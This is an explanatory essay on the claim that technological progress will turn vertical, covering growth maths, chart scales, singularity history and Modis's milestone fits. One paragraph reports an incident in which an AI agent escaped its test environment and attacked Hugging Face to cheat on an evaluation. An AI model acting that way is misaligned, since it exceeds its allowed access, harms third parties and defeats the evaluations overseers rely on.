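# Can technological progress become so fast that its curve looks vertical? How to judge the claim and forecast under it

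## The claim that progress will turn vertical

Accelerating change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster because each generation of tools helps people build the next. In its boldest form, it is a forecast that at some point in this century a graph of technological progress will rise almost straight up, and that life afterward will have little in common with life before. Most writers call this event the technological singularity, though the Australian writer Damien Broderick called it the Spike. Mathematicians, economists, computer scientists and science-fiction writers have argued about it since the 1950s, and recently Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Elon Musk have spoken of it as already happening.

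### Growth rates, doublings and two kinds of chart

The growth rate of a quantity is its increase over a period as a share of its size at the start. A town of 1,000 people that gains 50 in a year has a growth rate of 5 percent a year. The doubling time is how long the quantity takes to double. At a steady 5 percent a year, the town doubles about every 14 years, so it has about 2,000 people after 14 years, 4,000 after 28 and 8,000 after 42. Growth is exponential when its rate is constant, which makes every doubling take the same time.

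A town of 1,000 people that grows 5 percent a year gains 50 people in the first year and about 400 a year by the time it has 8,000. The yearly gain rises, but the growth rate stays the same. Writing about acceleration often confuses the two. "Progress is speeding up" may mean only that each year adds more than the last, which is true of all exponential growth, or it may mean that the growth rate itself is rising, which is a much stronger claim.

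On an ordinary, linear axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis, they stand for equal multiples, so the steps from 1 to 10, from 10 to 100 and from 100 to 1,000 are all the same height, and exponential growth becomes a straight line. *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), gives the internet as an example. It grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. Both increases are fourfold, so they have the same height on a logarithmic chart. On a linear chart tall enough to show 80 million nodes, the earlier increase takes up less than a thousandth of the height, so the internet seems to appear suddenly.

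Few things double for ever. An S-curve, or logistic curve, starts out exponential and levels off at a ceiling. If 1 percent of households own a new appliance and the share at first doubles every year, the yearly figures might run 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91 percent. The first few are hard to tell from an exponential. The share climbs fastest around the halfway mark, then more slowly as fewer households are left to buy the appliance.

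### Three ways to be vertical

"The curve looks vertical" can be a remark about a drawing, about a formula or about people.

**(a) Vertical on the chart.** Kurzweil retells the story of the inventor of chess, who asked for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. If the grains are plotted on a linear chart ten centimetres high, the curve reaches the top at square 64 but is less than a millimetre high at square 57, so it looks vertical at the right-hand edge. If the chart instead ends at square 32 and the axis is rescaled, the curve looks just as vertical there. Altman writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that, to people living on such a curve, it "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". The technology writer Kevin Kelly was more sceptical. He argued on the blog The Technium that if Benjamin Franklin had plotted the same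 kind of graph in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800.

How steep the curve looks also depends on which quantity is plotted. Broderick (2001), in *Excerpts from The Spike*, follows the largest known prime number, whose length went from 909,525 digits in January 1998 to more than two million in June 1999. This growth can be correctly described in two ways: the number of digits doubled a little more than once in sixteen months, and the number itself doubled every eleven seconds. Broderick found the first description boring and preferred the second.

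**(b) Vertical in the formula.** Some formulas reach infinity at a finite date, where their curve has a vertical asymptote. Suppose a quantity first doubles in eight years, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. Eight plus four plus two plus one and so on never exceeds sixteen, so an unlimited number of doublings fits within sixteen years. The asymptote remains however the axis is rescaled, even on a logarithmic scale. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that the word "singularity" came from mathematics with this meaning, a growth rate that goes to infinity. No real quantity becomes infinite, so such a formula must stop describing the world some time before the date of the asymptote, though it may describe the world well until then.

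**(c) Too fast for people to respond.** Change can happen faster than people can notice it, decide and act. The test compares the doubling time of the change with the time people need to respond. If something doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between a government office's annual budgets, and 64-fold over the two years that a new law might need. This growth is exponential, so it has no vertical asymptote and stays a straight line on a logarithmic chart for as long as it lasts.

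So either of (b) and (c) can be true without the other. In the example with the asymptote sixteen years away, no doubling takes less than two years until year fourteen, and an office with a yearly budget could keep up for most of that time. If a formula's first doubling takes eight centuries, growth can have an asymptote and still cause no problems for a thousand years.

Of the three, (c) matters most in practice and is the hardest to define precisely. It applies only to quantities that somebody has to respond to. The number of digits in the largest known prime doubled in sixteen months, for example, but no parliament had to respond. Whether (c) holds also depends on how long a response takes, which may itself change. Kurzweil wrote that progress would "rupture our ability to follow it", but he was referring to unenhanced humans and expected people who had merged with their machines to keep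 up. Altman holds that "people are capable of adapting to almost anything". Neither gives a figure for how quickly people can adapt, so their disagreement with more worried observers is hard to settle.

### From von Neumann to the Spike

The earliest well-known statement of the idea is second-hand. The mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957. In a long obituary, *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is a single sentence, with no graph or date, and it mentions technology and "the mode of human life" but not thinking machines. Ulam also wrote that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were amazingly correct,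 but that the calamity he thought extremely likely soon after the war did not come.

The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century, but nobody built one.

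Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, joined the two ideas and popularized the word "singularity". Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, gave the paper at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He read von Neumann as still thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, the singularity was essentially the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which existing models of the future would fail. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a range that still has a few years left. He also listed symptoms to watch for, one of which comes close to a measurement of (c). When he began to write, radical ideas took decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 the lead time seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he allowed that he might only be losing his imagination with age.

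In notes for a talk, Vinge (2005) explained "singularity" by analogy with mathematics, as a place where some regularity is lost, but "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". His claim therefore does not require a vertical asymptote. He also left open how fast the transition would happen. In a "soft takeoff" it would take years, and people might argue about when it began. In a "hard takeoff" it could be over in less than 100 hours.

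Broderick's book *The Spike*, whose first edition the SF Encyclopedia dates to 1997, made the image of the graph prominent. A review that Tor Publishing Group reprints traces the title to a line on a graph of the world's scientific progress, "rapidly jutting upward". But in a mailing-list exchange that Dan Clemmensen (1998) quotes, Broderick says that he only wanted a quick and memorable synonym for Vinge's term "singularity". He also described a series of S-curves, each levelling off, with a larger curve climbing through them and off the top of the page. As to whether that curve would come down again, he wrote, "Who can say". When a correspondent thought that the singularity would look more like a step function or a vertical wall, Broderick agreed, but he called the name "Wall" "rather a bummer of a meme".

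Clemmensen, a software developer whom Broderick quotes at length, described the relation between (b) and (c) more exactly than most. He expected growth to become faster than exponential and conceded that this was not a mathematical singularity, but argued that with so much change in so short a time there would be "no effective difference". He also predicted a singularity by May 1, 2006. None occurred by then, which counts against his timing but doesn't affect the distinction between (b) and (c).

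### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil's 2001 essay turned the picture of a vertical curve into a claim that data can test. Kurzweil argues that the growth rate of technology itself increases, for three reasons. First, people use the better methods from one stage of technology to create the next, so progress speeds up further progress. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, which adds a second layer of growth. Third, each particular method, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, follows an S-curve and levels off, but a new method then takes over and the larger trend continues.

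Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 would buy. On a logarithmic scale, his line bends upwards, whereas a constant growth rate would have produced a straight line. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year when he wrote. Those doubling times correspond to growth of roughly 26 percent, 41 percent and 100 percent a year.

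In the essay's best-known estimate, Kurzweil says that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the year 2000, because the pace doubles every decade. A pace that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth, like the rising number of newcomers in the town, and doesn't require the growth rate to increase. The estimate is also a little high. A pace that doubles smoothly every ten years gives just under 15,000 years of progress in a century, and reaching 20,000 requires counting each decade at the speed it attains only at its end. Kurzweil adds that the doubling is itself getting faster, which would raise the total. A larger problem is that nobody has a standard measure of a year of progress.

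Kurzweil expected double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially, not a literal infinity. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked through such equations in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* and called one double exponential "vastly fast", but found no singularity in it. In 2001 Kurzweil described the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase of exponential growth" and said that growth rates stay finite. In the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the capacity of the universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, though he speculated that a civilisation able to colonise other universes might exceed that limit.

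The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his 49 machines implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000, eight months in 2050 and four months in 2100. The doubling time keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the curve is never vertical in sense (b). Measured against a yearly budget, it became vertical in sense (c) around 2015, when the doubling time fell below twelve months. If speed per dollar had followed that curve, nothing on the chart would have distinguished that year from the years around it.

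In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, observes that Kurzweil's model avoids an asymptote by assuming that spending on computers grows at a steady rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If growing knowledge also made the world richer and so raised that spending, the same equations would reach infinity at a finite date. Sandberg reports that, in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster than a double exponential because infinite information seemed so unlikely to him. That is a sensible reason to expect a formula that reaches infinity to break down before then, but a weaker reason to think that growth could not follow it for a while.

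### Nine meanings of one word

By the time of Sandberg's survey, "singularity" had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop the term. Sandberg counted nine in the literature. The right-hand column below compares each with the three senses of "vertical".

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What it claims | Vertical in which sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | (a); (c) once doublings are short enough |
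| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of new technology | None necessarily |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems make themselves smarter still | Usually (c); (b) only if the feedback is strong enough |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Something more intelligent than humans comes to exist | None necessarily |
| Prediction horizon | Nobody can foresee what follows | Often (c), though the reason may be strangeness rather than speed |
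| Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organisation | None necessarily |
| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis | (b) in some models, as a sign that the regime must change |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve and starts to slow | (a) at most, since the steepest part is already the turning point |
| Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | (b) |

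Sandberg says that few people, if any, find the last of these plausible. The one possible exception he names is the physicist Frank Tipler, whose theory involves the collapse of the universe. The objection that nothing physical can be infinite is therefore correct, but it applies to almost no one's view. Sandberg complains that the mathematical term "singularity" has led people to dismiss the whole subject on that ground. Someone who uses the term to mean an inflexion point, by contrast, is predicting a slowdown.

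People still disagree about what "singularity" means. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Altman told a podcast in July 2026 that "we are now, like, in the singularity", and that Musk wrote much the same on X. Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, disagreed with Altman because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. Jackson therefore judges the singularity by who sets a machine's goals, which the shape of a progress curve may not show.

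## Choosing what to measure and how to draw it

Anyone who judges the claim by a curve's shape must first choose what to plot on the vertical axis and what scale to use. These choices can make the same events look flat, steady or vertical.

### The missing knee

A quantity that doubles every 2 years grows about a millionfold in 40 years. Plotted on an ordinary axis, it reaches a tenth of its final height in year 33.4, because the remaining tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. The last 6.6 years therefore fill the top 90 percent of the chart, and the last 2 years fill the top half. Any 40-year stretch of this growth has the same shape, whether it runs from 1900 to 1940 or from 1986 to 2026.

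A quantity that doubles every two years is 2^(t/2) times its starting value after t years. Ten years later it is 2^((t+10)/2) times its starting value, or 32 × 2^(t/2). Moving ten years along the curve therefore has the same effect as multiplying every height by 32, and dividing the numbers on the vertical axis by 32 makes the later stretch look identical to the earlier one. So an exponential has no "knee" where slow growth turns into fast growth, and the bend that people see depends on where the chart ends.

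Kurzweil relied on the knee anyway. In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined it as the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable, and he wrote that information technology was just reaching it. The blog post *Singularity is near* (2005) quotes the investor Steve Jurvetson's reply that if you wait five years and plot the trend again, the knee will have moved forward five years.

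The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis agrees that exponentials have no knees, but he tried to give the word "knee" a useful meaning. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he assumes that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. At 13 percent of its ceiling, an S-curve is already visibly below its original exponential, which would be 15 percent higher. Modis also thinks that growth has no serious effect on society before it reaches roughly 10 percent of its ceiling, though he puts American oil at only 7 percent in the early 1930s, when cars had replaced almost all horses. On these figures, a trend that has just begun to matter can still grow by a factor of 7 to 14 before reaching its ceiling.

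The arithmetic is right, but the 10 percent rule is weak. A technology's effect on society depends on how much of it there is, not on how close it is to a ceiling. Computing has already had serious effects, yet it uses a tiny share of the 10^90 calculations per second that Kurzweil thought the universe could support. Modis could answer that the practical ceiling is far lower, but he couldn't find it from the early part of an S-curve, which looks the same whether the ceiling is ten or a billion times higher.

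### One record, three shapes

A logarithmic axis gets rid of the false knee, but you still have to choose what to plot. Chess programs show how much that choice matters. The usual measure of a player's strength is the Elo rating, on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year and always plays the same opponent, which never improves.

| Year | Elo lead over the opponent | Odds of winning | Games won, ignoring draws |
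|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| 8 | −400 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 16 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 24 | +400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 32 | +800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

All three columns describe the same program playing the same games. Its Elo rating rises in a straight line, its odds of winning grow exponentially, doubling every 2.4 years, and its share of games won follows an S-curve that has almost levelled off.

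The philosopher Toby Ord illustrates this point with chess in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' scores gives the odds of one beating the other. Linear gains in Elo are therefore exponential gains in the basic measure. Ord notes that some papers contrast chess, where AI improves "only linearly", with fields where it improves faster, but he finds it unclear whether "linear" or "exponential" is the better description.

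### Infinities that come from the measure

The choice of measure can even create a vertical asymptote. Suppose that a machine completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly and gains one percentage point a month. Its reliability rises in a straight line and stops at 100 percent after ten months. The average number of tasks between failures, however, starts at 10 and reaches 20 after five months, 40 after seven and a half, 100 after nine, and 1,000 after nine months and 27 days. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the number becomes infinite at ten months. In the tenth month the machine gains the same one point as in every other month, which is enough to end its mistakes at these tasks.

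Ord, who also uses failures and reliability as his example, borrows a distinction from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity was a coordinate singularity, meaning that it came from the choice of coordinates and other coordinates remove it. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, which no choice of coordinates removes. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, also compares his "singularity" to the event horizon, as a boundary that is hard to see past but has nothing infinite at it. For a measure of technology, the practical test is whether a second reasonable measure of the same performance stays finite on the critical date.

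This matters for the time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI. Introduced by the evaluation group METR, it is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It has been growing at least exponentially, and Ord points out that it behaves rather like the time between failures. If it became infinite, the system could do tasks of any length of the kind in METR's test, though it might still fail at almost half of them.

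A system with an infinite time horizon could still be bad at things the test leaves out, such as Ord's examples of learning continually on the job, learning from few examples, and creativity. Another system might solve much harder problems of the same kind, or solve the same ones with far less computing power. An infinite time horizon would be a remarkable achievement and a good reason to write a harder test, but it would not mean unlimited intelligence.

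### Does general capability have units?

Chess at least has an agreed aim, winning, but "general capability" does not. Ord identifies two difficulties. The first is that people disagree about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet, for example, holds that it is the ability to learn new skills efficiently, so a system with many skills might still not be very intelligent if it needed enormous amounts of data to learn them. The second is that even people who agree on the concept must decide how much weight to give each ability, such as mathematics or conversation.

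The second difficulty is that even an agreed ranking of all AI systems from worst to best would not fix the distances between them. Length has natural units because two one-metre rods laid end to end make two metres, but nobody knows how to combine two chatbots into one that is twice as capable. Any set of numbers that keeps the systems in the right order fits the ranking equally well, so an analyst can choose a scale on which progress across the same systems speeds up, slows down or follows a straight line. Some scales also lack a meaningful zero. Adding 1,000 points to every Elo rating would change no prediction about any game, but it would change how long a rating takes to "double".

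This is a serious objection to any chart of AI capability, and it weakens claims of exponential progress as much as claims of a slowdown. But some questions can still be answered. Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without limit, the other does too. Odds and Elo ratings are similar in this sense. If the odds went to infinity in March, the Elo rating would too, because it rises with the logarithm of the odds, which has no upper limit. Somebody looking for a vertical asymptote can use either. The percentage of games won is not similar to them, since it can never pass 100.

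A narrow measure can also be dissimilar to a broad one. If AI systems became infinitely efficient in their use of computing power, they might still do poorly at work whose quality no program can check, because much recent progress has come from training on problems with checkable answers. Ord's reply to the objection therefore holds for conclusions about asymptotes only when the measures are similar, and it does not hold for the claim that growth is exponential.

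Dates also stay the same when the units change. If one system can first do a certain job in March and another can first do a harder job in July, the gap is four months on any scale. Such dates are often more useful than an index's doubling time for judging whether people can respond in time.

### Charts of historical milestones

One way around the problem of units is to count events. If important events come closer together over time, progress is speeding up, whatever its units. Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity" plots how long ago each event happened on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. The points form what The Technium calls a "beautiful laser straight rush" across millions of years.

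The next difficulty is choosing which milestones to list. Kurzweil drew partly on a list that Modis had compiled. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) began with 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice might be biased, so he gathered 13 lists containing 302 dates in total. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, and a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. Where dates clustered, Modis took the peak of the cluster as one "canonical" milestone. This gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

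This is more careful than using one person's list, but it leaves two problems. Of the first twelve lists, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis thought its calendar format distorted the dates. He added his own list as a thirteenth, partly to fill the gap, so the most recent points depend largely on his judgement. He also sorted the dates into time buckets that widen towards the past, choosing the widths so that "each bucket receives one cluster of milestones". This helps to space the milestones evenly on a logarithmic axis before anyone fits a curve.

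Lists of this kind also tend to over-count recent events. Records of the last century are fuller, its inventions are still in use, and nobody yet knows which of them will matter in a thousand years. Modis's list combines the first cells with nuclei, the invention of sex and the arrival of atmospheric oxygen into one entry, but has three entries for the twentieth century. Each extra recent entry shortens a gap between events, and the chart presents short recent gaps as acceleration.

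Even a list without this bias can produce a straight line. Suppose exactly one important event happened every year for 10,000 years. A historian keeps three events from the last ten years, three from the 90 years before, three from the 900 before that and three from the 9,000 before that. On a log-log chart of time before the present, those twelve events fall close to a straight line, even though the rate of events never changed. The points can't scatter much, because an event 1,000 years ago cannot be more than 1,000 years from the next event on the list.

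We can use Modis's dates to test Kelly's remark that Franklin's chart would have put the singularity in 1800. The table gives each gap between dates as a share of the time before the present, first for a chart drawn in 2000 and then for one drawn in 1800. If the shares are equal, the chart shows a straight line.

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Gap to next, as share of that time | Years before 1800 | Gap to next, as share of that time |
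|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cities | 11,000 | 55% | 10,800 | 56% |
| Wheel, writing | 4,907 | 50% | 4,707 | 52% |
| Greek democracy, Buddha | 2,437 | 41% | 2,237 | 45% |
| Zero, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 63% | 1,240 | 73% |
| Renaissance, printing | 539 | 59% | 339 | 93% |
| Industrial revolution | 223 | 55% | 23 | – |
| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50% | – | – |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 90% | – | – |

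Someone using the same list in 1800 would have drawn a similar line, a little more ragged at the end, that pointed to 1800. The milestones may well have come faster over time, but a straight line on this chart is poor evidence that they did, and it doesn't help predict when something will happen.

In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended the line on Kurzweil's log-log plot to his own day and asked why the singularity was not already imminent. *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) reports his estimate that major innovations should have been arriving about once a week. Kurzweil answered that extending a log-log plot is not valid. He has a point, because a logarithmic axis of time before the present cannot include the present itself. But if the line cannot be extended, the chart cannot be used to predict when anything will happen.

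Other researchers have fitted formulas to the milestones on an ordinary time axis. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) give the rate of milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list as 2.054 divided by the number of years left until 2029, which puts a vertical asymptote in that year. For a separate list by the physicist Alexander Panov, the asymptote falls in 2027. They warn against trusting such dates, since milestones arrive one at a time and the step-by-step version of their model never reaches infinity at a finite date. Another, simpler reason for caution is that their appendix repeats Modis's ages but counts them back from 2020, where he counted from 2000, which moves the internet from 1995 to 2015. A 20-year shift matters a great deal to a forecast for 2029, though it is negligible for milestones as old as the Cambrian explosion.

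### Modis's S-curve

Modis himself used the 28 milestones to predict a slowdown. He defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, so the added complexity is a constant divided by the gap, and halving the gap doubles the added complexity. For the horizontal axis, he used each milestone's number in the list instead of its date.

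Modis tried two curves on that axis. The first was an exponential, in which each gap between milestones is shorter than the last by the same factor, here about 2.1. Such gaps add up to a finite time, so the curve has a vertical asymptote at about 2020 when redrawn against the calendar. The second was the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve, which rises to a peak at the midpoint and then falls. The bell-shaped curve fitted somewhat better, with a confidence level of 70 percent, compared with 30 percent for the exponential. It peaked at milestone 27.89, or about 1990, and Modis concluded that milestones would become less frequent after that.

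The statistics do not rule out either curve, and Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, concedes that they describe the data about equally well except at the most recent point. That point is the 45-year gap between his 1950 cluster around DNA and nuclear energy and his 1995 milestone, the internet. His exponential implies a gap of about 29 years. If he had put a milestone in 1979, perhaps the personal computer, the exponential would have passed through it. The case for a peak in 1990 depends heavily on one entry, in the part of the list where he had the least help from other authors.

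The two curves gave different forecasts. The exponential predicted five more milestones by 2021, while the S-curve predicted the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In 2024 Modis wrote that none of the five had appeared and that he saw no reason to revise his conclusion. This counts against the exponential. Anyone defending it has to name five events since 1995 that rank with the transistor or the industrial revolution.

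The S-curve has not predicted well either. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than Modis had forecast. As recently as 2024, he had written that there had been no milestone since the internet. The new date makes the gap after the internet 28 years, compared with 45 years for the gap before it, although his 2002 paper had said that the gaps would lengthen. The new list also changes the dates of old events, moving the domestication of fire, for example, from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago.

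A new fit that uses only human milestones places the peak between the internet and AI and predicts the next milestone for about 2050. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that how much complexity AI adds will remain unknown until that next milestone arrives. The method can therefore never measure the latest milestone. In 2002 Modis placed his peak about ten years earlier, and in 2026 he still places it at about the present.

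## Telling exponential growth from faster growth

Modis fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the same milestones almost equally well, but the two curves gave opposite forecasts. This problem can arise with any record of growth, because very different curves can look alike for a long time. They differ in how the speed of growth depends on the level already reached.

### One equation for many curves

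Call the level of some quantity A. It could be the population of a town or the computing speed that $1,000 buys. One equation produces many of the usual growth curves:

speed of increase = k × A^p

The constant k scales the speed of growth, and the growth exponent p determines how strongly the level affects that speed. When p is 0, the quantity gains the same amount every year, so its curve is a straight line. When p is 1/2, the quantity has to quadruple before it grows twice as fast. When p is 1, doubling the level doubles the speed, and growth is exponential. When p is 2, doubling the level quadruples the speed. Growth is hyperbolic for every p above 1.

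Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k × A^(p−1). At p = 1 the level drops out, so the growth rate is constant. Below 1 the growth rate falls as the quantity grows, and above 1 it rises. (These formulas use the growth rate at a single moment, compounded continuously, so a rate of 5 percent a year adds slightly more than 5 percent over a full year.)

When p is above 1, a short calculation gives the date of the vertical asymptote. The trick is to follow 1/A^(p−1), which shrinks to zero as A goes to infinity. By the chain rule of calculus, it changes at a speed of −(p−1) × A^(−p) times the speed of A. The speed of A is k × A^p, so the powers of A cancel and leave −(p−1) × k, which is constant. So 1/A^(p−1) falls in a straight line from its starting value, 1/A0^(p−1), where A0 is the starting level. It reaches zero at time

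t* = 1 / ((p−1) × k × A0^(p−1))

Since k × A0^(p−1) is the growth rate at the start, t* = 1 / ((p−1) × starting growth rate). The formula works from any starting point. If you apply it again after the level has doubled, A0 is twice as large and the time left is shorter by a factor of 2^(p−1). Each doubling therefore takes the same share of the time left, and is shorter than the previous doubling by the same factor. The table shows the results for something that now grows 5 percent a year.

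| Growth exponent p | Years to the asymptote | Factor by which each doubling is shorter than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 1.41 |
| 1.1 | 200 | 1.07 |
| 1.01 | 2,000 | 1.007 |
| 1 | never | 1 |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec wrote that he was surprised to get an asymptote just by changing the exponent from 1 to 2. He then found that the asymptote moves later as the exponent falls toward 1 and disappears only when the exponent reaches 1.

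This makes exponential growth look like a fluke, and economists call it a "knife-edge" case. But Sandberg describes a 2007 economics paper with an argument, based on the same mathematics, that growth in knowledge must be exponential. If p is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date, and if p is below 1, it started from nothing at a finite date in the past. According to the paper, both are implausible, so p must be 1. Sandberg objects, rightly, that a simplified model doesn't have to hold for all time.

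The value of t* depends heavily on p. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) takes processor speed as a rough measure of AI and assumes that it doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 46 percent. He assumes that p is 1 until machines match the engineers who design them, then jumps to 2. The asymptote comes 2.2 years after the jump. If p rose only to 1.1, it would come after almost 22 years. Kendiukhov concedes that we cannot tell from the present trend how growth will depend on intelligence after machines match their designers, because any such function fits the trend with a suitable value of k.

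### Two curves that start alike

Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and reach 2 after two years. One grows exponentially and equals 2^(t/2) after t years. The other grows hyperbolically with p = 2, so its reciprocal falls in a straight line, reaching 1/2 after two years and zero after four. The quantity itself equals 4/(4−t).

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
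| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 4 |
| 3.6 | 3.48 | 10 |
| 3.96 | 3.95 | 100 |
| 4 | 4 | no value |

During the first two years the exponential quantity is ahead by at most about 6 percent, so someone whose readings may be off by 10 percent could not tell the two apart. The hyperbolic quantity takes about two years and eight months from the start to lead by 20 percent, and by then only sixteen months remain before its asymptote.

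The growth rates differ noticeably sooner than the levels do. The exponential quantity grows at a steady 35 percent a year, while the hyperbolic quantity's annual growth rate rises from 25 to 50 percent over the first two years. But growth rates are harder to measure. The hyperbolic quantity grows 14 percent in the first half-year and 25 percent in the fourth half-year. If each reading may be off by 5 percent, each of these growth figures may be off by about ten points, which is nearly the whole difference between them.

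With p = 2, each doubling takes half the time left before the asymptote. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (Nielsen, 2017) gives an example with an asymptote near 2078. A doubling that starts in 1000 takes 540 years, one that starts in 1100 takes 490, and one that starts in 2000 takes 40. Nielsen stresses that such a curve has no moment when slow growth changes to explosive growth, because its reciprocal falls in a straight line throughout. People who see a long stagnation followed by a takeoff may be looking at a single process.

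A list of shrinking doubling times is good evidence that growth is not exponential, so Nielsen goes too far when he also says that nobody should describe such growth by its doubling time. But he is right that forecasts should not hold the doubling time fixed. For example, the "rule of 70" estimates the doubling time as 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. At the start of the hyperbolic example, it gives 2.8 years for a doubling that takes 2 years.

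### Faster than exponential, without an asymptote

A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and after ten years it has more than 300 digits. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so each doubling takes less time than the last. But each year contains only a finite number of doublings, so the quantity is finite on every date. This is double-exponential growth, the kind Kurzweil expected for computing. Its growth rate rises by the same amount each time the level, A, doubles, so the speed of increase is proportional to A × log A.

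In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil gave a reason why growth might take this form. He thought that the internet's value to each user rises only with the logarithm of its size, so its total value is the number of users times that logarithm. Ord independently suggests a similar mechanism for AI researchers, each of whom might become slightly more productive as their number grows. Both mechanisms are possible, but neither Kurzweil nor Ord has measured one.

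In a gentler case, a quantity grows by 10 percent in the first month, 20 percent in the second, 30 percent in the third and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting size, and after three years more than a quadrillion times. Growth that fast would overwhelm any institution, but its curve has no vertical asymptote either. Ord gives the formula for the continuously compounded version as e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. He uses this example to warn against treating rising growth rates as proof of hyperbolic growth.

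Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, distinguish the two outcomes. In a "Type I growth explosion" the growth rate rises without limit over time, and in a "Type II growth explosion" output becomes infinite at a finite date. Models built only on A^p can produce the second kind but not the first, because any p above 1 gives a vertical asymptote. Fitting such a model to rising growth rates will therefore always produce an asymptote, whether or not the data support one.

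### The test for an asymptote

A more general equation lets the speed of increase be any function of the level, f(A). A small step up from level A then takes the size of the step divided by f(A). Adding up the time for all the steps from A0 to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

If the total time is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote at that time; otherwise it has none. The speed must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth will stall first.

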